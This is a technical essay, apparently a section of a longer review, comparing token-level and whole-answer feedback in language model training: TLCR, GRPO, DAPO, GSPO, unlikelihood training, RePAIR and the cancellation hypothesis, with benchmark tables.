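*TLCR* (2024), from a team at the university KAIST, the company Kakao Brain and two other universities, describes a test of token-level rewards on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data. People had compared only whole answers, so the team used GPT-4 to work out which tokens were to blame:

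1. GPT-4 reads the preferred and the rejected answer, then improves the rejected one with as few edits as possible.
2. Software compares the two versions. Tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced count as negative, tokens it put in count as positive, and the rest are neutral.
3. A separate model learns to predict from the preceding text the probability D that a token is positive.
4. During PPO, each token earns a reward of 2D − 1, which lies between −1 and 1.

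Suppose the rejected answer is "The bridge opened in 1923" and GPT-4 changes only the year, to 1932. The model then learns that "1923" is bad and "1932" is good in that position, while a whole-answer reward model learns only that the edited sentence is better.

The team trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters and averaged the results over three runs. GPT-4 graded the answers to MT-Bench on a scale from 1 to 10.

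| Training | Unit of reward | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 3.90 |
| PPO, GPT-4's edited pairs | Whole answer | 4.21 |
| PPO, original human pairs | Whole answer | 4.68 |
| PPO, rewards of −1, 0 or 1 | Token | 4.89 |
| PPO, continuous rewards | Token | 5.04 |

Scoring tokens increased PPO's gain over SFT by almost half, from 0.78 to 1.14 points. On the AlpacaEval questions, GPT-4 preferred the model with continuous token rewards to the one trained on the human pairs 77% of the time. Five people also chose the best of four models' answers to 100 prompts. The model with continuous token rewards received 45% of their votes, compared with the 25% it would get if all four models were equal.

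GPT-4's help is the obvious confound. The run on edited pairs addresses it by giving a whole-answer reward model the same rewritten text. That run did worse than PPO on the human pairs, so the rewritten text was evidently not enough by itself. But a whole-answer reward model may learn little from two answers that differ by a few words, so this control may understate what whole-answer scoring could do with GPT-4's help. GPT-4 also graded both automatic tests, and it may favour the kinds of edits it makes. The human votes suggest that this bias isn't the whole explanation.

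Token rewards also create an incentive to change the length of answers, because the total reward depends on length. The model wrote longer answers when the team removed the negative rewards, since each answer could then earn more positive ones, and shorter answers when they removed the positive rewards, since these incurred fewer penalties. Training was stable with both, but the published win rates don't adjust for length.

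Later methods obtain token credit without a second annotator. *S2T-RLHF* divides the reward model's score among the sentences of an answer and then among their tokens, so that the sentence rewards add up to the original score. The whole-answer advantage still determines whether the update makes the answer more or less likely, and the shares set how strongly the update acts on each token. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the token probabilities at each position. It gives more credit where GRPO's update to the sampled token agrees with the direction of that gradient.

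The TLCR results contradict the simple form of the hypothesis, which predicts that a finer signal will do worse. They don't show that judging whole answers is unnecessary, because the information in the finer signal still comes from comparisons of whole answers. In TLCR, GPT-4 is given both complete answers before it edits one, and the other two methods start from a score or advantage for the whole answer.

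Smaller units also have drawbacks. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) considers estimating the value of a piece of reasoning by sampling many continuations and counting how often they succeed. If a 20-token step raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points and each token contributes equally, a single token's effect is only half a point. The number of samples needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so each token needs 400 times as many samples as the step. Testing all 20 tokens therefore takes about 8,000 times as many. This calculation doesn't apply when one token accounts for most of the effect, as the year does in the answer about the bridge. The paper also notes that the same words can be divided into tokens in several ways, so a token's credit depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

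### Ratios and averages

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, "token-level" and "sequence-level" usually refer to the correction for outdated samples or to how the software averages the loss. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO differ in these respects. All three sample G answers to a prompt and give answer i, with T_i tokens, a single group-relative advantage A_i. Let ρ_(i,t) be the importance ratio for token t. Leaving out the KL penalty, GRPO maximizes

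(1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t min[ρ_(i,t) A_i, clip(ρ_(i,t)) A_i]

where clip restricts the ratio to a narrow range around 1. DAPO keeps the token ratios but divides by the total number of tokens:

[1 / Σ_i T_i] Σ_i Σ_t min[ρ_(i,t) A_i, clip(ρ_(i,t)) A_i]

It also raises the upper clipping limit and skips prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. GSPO replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean over the answer:

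s_i = (ρ_(i,1) × … × ρ_(i,T_i))^(1/T_i)

and maximizes

(1/G) Σ_i min[s_i A_i, clip(s_i) A_i]

Suppose a correct answer has four tokens with ratios of 1.5, 1, 1 and 1, and the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2. GRPO stops raising the first token's probability but keeps raising the other three. GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole answer, here 1.11, so it keeps raising all four. If that ratio passed 1.2, GSPO would stop training on all four. *HISPO* (2026) explains that clipping whole answers makes updates more stable at the level of the answer but treats a long chain of reasoning as a single block. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that GSPO often needs a cautious clipping range, which can slow learning.

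None of this changes the unit of judgment, since A_i is the same in all three formulas. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so the GRPO and GSPO gradients are identical. They diverge only as the model moves away from the one that generated the answers. The choice between token and answer ratios can determine whether a long reinforcement learning run stays stable, but it can't be what SFT is missing, because ordinary SFT has no importance ratios.

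In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace GRPO's average with a token-level one. They argue that with GRPO's average, the model learns too little from good long answers and training doesn't penalize rambling or repetition enough. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, adding their changes one at a time. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 30% with plain GRPO to 41% after three other changes, then to 42% with token-level averaging and 50% after they removed prompts whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong. They acknowledge that token-level averaging added little accuracy, but value it for more stable training and healthier growth in answer length. Because the changes were cumulative, the one-point gain also depends on their order.

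*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* tests the effect of GSPO's ratio separately from that of its clipping. It trains a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics twice, both times with whole-answer clipping but only once with the whole-answer ratio as a weight. The two learning curves mostly overlap, which suggests that most of GSPO's effect comes from the clipping. The experiment doesn't compare clipping by answer with clipping by token.

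*Token-Level Policy Optimization* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) varied the ratio and the average separately. Its method, TEPO, combines GSPO's ratio with DAPO's average and adds a selective KL penalty. The table leaves out that penalty and gives Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests, which was 13.3% before training.

| Importance ratio | Average taken over | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
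| Each token | All tokens together | 30.85 |
| None | All tokens together | 31.91 |
| Whole answer | Each answer, then all answers | 31.33 |
| Whole answer | All tokens together | 32.21 |

(The paper's averages are a little over two points below the plain means of the seven scores, but the plain means give the same ranking.)

The best combination pairs a coarse ratio with a fine average, so neither unit is better for both. The choice of units changed the result by at most 1.4 points, which is small compared with the more than 17 points that every version gained from reinforcement learning. A second run of the token-ratio version scored 30.30, about half a point below the first, and longer training raised that version to about 31.7. Removing the ratio worked better than using token ratios, even though training used each batch for eight updates.

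### Penalizing repetition

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. A token-level loss can fail to penalize this, because each repeated word may be likely given the text before it. Researchers have tried both token-level and sequence-level remedies, using automatic counts of repetition instead of human preferences.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty for unwanted tokens to the usual loss:

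−Σ_c log[1 − p(c | x_<t)]

where p is the model's probability for an unwanted token c at position t. This pushes the logit of c down by p, so a token with a probability of 0.9 gets nine times the push of a token with a probability of 0.1. (Rafailov and colleagues used the name "unlikelihood" for a different loss, which lowers the log-probability of a whole rejected answer.)

In the token-level version, the model reads a human-written passage, and the unwanted tokens are words that have already appeared in it, except for the correct next word. In the sequence-level version, the model writes its own continuation, and a token is unwanted only if it belongs to a phrase that the continuation has already used. The token-level version therefore often discourages a second "the" in a normal sentence, while the sequence-level version discourages it only if it is part of a longer repeated phrase.

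Fine-tuning with the sequence-level version substantially reduced repetition in fewer than 1,500 updates. But both versions add up penalties for individual tokens. They differ in where the prefixes come from and how they decide which tokens are mistakes. The sequence-level version's better results could therefore come from training on the model's own text, which also reduces exposure bias, or from a more sensible definition of a mistake.

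Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, worked with pruned models, from which developers have removed some of the weights to make them cheaper to run. Pruned models are especially prone to loops. For RePAIR, the team found the point where a pruned model began to repeat itself and had the original model continue from there. The repetitive text and the clean continuation form a pair, and the loss is

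L = max(0, m + ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻)

where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average token losses on the clean and repetitive continuations, and m is a margin. They also trained DPO on the same pairs. The table shows results for a pruned Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better in every column.

| Training | Repeated 3-token phrases (%) | Repeated 6-token phrases (%) | Perplexity |
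|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.88 | 6.56 | 23.05 |
| DPO | 9.76 | 3.45 | 23.29 |
| RePAIR | 8.28 | 3.01 | 23.72 |

Lee, Park and colleagues present this as a comparison of token-level and sequence-level supervision, and conclude that finer signals work better against repetition. But the RePAIR loss, like DPO's, compares two complete continuations. It closely resembles SimPO and the max-margin loss from translation, since it uses average log-probabilities, a margin and no reference model. DPO uses summed log-probabilities and a reference model, and its updates fade gradually instead of stopping at a margin. RePAIR also keeps an SFT term that the paper's DPO objective lacks. Any of these differences could explain RePAIR's lead, which came with slightly higher perplexity. DPO still achieved 68% of RePAIR's reduction in 3-token repeats and 88% of its reduction in 6-token repeats.

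The same paper includes a true token-level baseline, the token-level unlikelihood penalty. In runs that also distilled the original model into the pruned one, this penalty lowered the share of outputs dominated by repetition from 7.3% to 5.4%, while RePAIR lowered it to 2.2%. On a pruned Llama 2 13B, the penalty raised the share from 1.1% to 1.5%, while RePAIR lowered it to 0.5%. RePAIR had the advantage of using the model's own loops as negative examples and the original model's text as positive ones. The team didn't test the sequence-level penalty because it needed too much memory.

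In a simpler experiment, the team took repetitive outputs from an unpruned model, replaced only the first two tokens of each loop with other highly likely tokens, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with ordinary sampling, and from 26.6% to 10.8% when the model always chose the likeliest token. The quality of the whole output often depended on just two tokens, which supports the forum argument for feedback on single tokens. But nobody could have identified those tokens without reading on to see the loop.

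### How whole-answer rewards give credit to tokens

GRPO multiplies the gradient of every token in an answer by the same number. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats this as a failure of credit assignment. If one good step makes an answer succeed, training reinforces the opening pleasantries as strongly as that step. This is true of a single answer, but each update combines many answers, and their effects on the words they share can cancel.

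Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, argue that this is how GRPO finds the tokens that matter. Suppose two of four answers to a question are right. GRPO gives each right answer a weight of +1 and each wrong one −1. "So" appears once in every answer, "check" in both right answers and one wrong one, and "guess" in both wrong ones. If all occurrences of a word affect one another equally, the net pushes are:

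| Word | In right answers | In wrong answers | Push from right answers only | Push from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 2 | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| check | 2 | 1 | +2 | +1 |
| guess | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Training on right answers alone reinforces "So" as much as "check". GRPO doesn't change the probability of "So", even though no one has labeled the word irrelevant. It also makes "check" more likely in the wrong answer, because the +2 from the right answers outweighs the −1 from the wrong one.

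In general, one small update changes the log-probability of token j by approximately

(η/N) [A_j |g_j|² + Σ_(k≠j) A_k (g_j · g_k)]

where η is the learning rate, N the number of tokens in the batch, g_j the gradient of token j's log-probability and A_k the weight of the answer containing token k. The first term is the token's own push, and the sum is the influence of all the others. For two occurrences of the same word with probabilities p_j and p_k, considering only the output layer, the overlap is

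g_j · g_k ≈ (h_j · h_k)(1 − p_j)(1 − p_k)

where h is the network's internal representation of the text before the word. If both probabilities are 0.5, the last two factors multiply to 0.25, but if both are 0.95, they multiply to only 0.0025. Different words usually overlap very little. The influence is therefore strongest between uncertain uses of the same word in similar contexts.

This is what the algebra of the policy gradient leads one to expect. In the toy model with a baseline of 0.38, AB has a weight of 0.62 and AA a weight of −0.38. The model follows an initial A with B 30% of the time, so the average weight on that A is

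0.3 × 0.62 − 0.7 × 0.38 = −0.08

which is exactly the token score calculated earlier from the chances of success. Any one answer gives the first token a misleading weight, but the average over many answers is right. Whole-answer rewards can therefore teach a model about individual tokens, given enough answers to compare. This answers part of the objection that the signal is too coarse to be useful, though it gives no reason to prefer a coarse signal to an accurate fine one.

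Cheng and colleagues measured the effect in models trained on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. The probability of nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their answer's weight. Right and wrong answers contained similar proportions of tokens that became more likely, and this pattern largely disappeared when training used only right answers. To test the formula, they removed uncertain occurrences of a word from the loss and looked at another occurrence of the same word. That occurrence was less likely after this update than after the full update in 75% of cases, compared with about 50% when they removed random tokens.

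They also checked whether the tokens that gained probability were useful. For a sample of tokens, they generated many continuations from just before and just after each one and compared the success rates. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely raised the success rate more, on average, than those it had made less likely, in both right and wrong answers. Training on right answers alone focused more on symbols and formatting, while GRPO focused more on the nouns, verbs and conjunctions that express the reasoning.

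If cancellation matters, right and wrong answers to the same question should be in the same update. Training software often splits them up at random. Cheng and colleagues tried keeping them together and also waiting until a batch contained enough answers of both kinds, while using a reward that judged whole answers in every run. With both changes, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 31.9% to 36.1% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 49.1% to 50.8% for a 4-billion-parameter one. When they deliberately put right and wrong answers in separate updates, performance dropped substantially. The largest gain came where ordinary GRPO had collapsed during training, so part of that gain reflects stability. Balancing the batches also meant discarding some of the generated answers.
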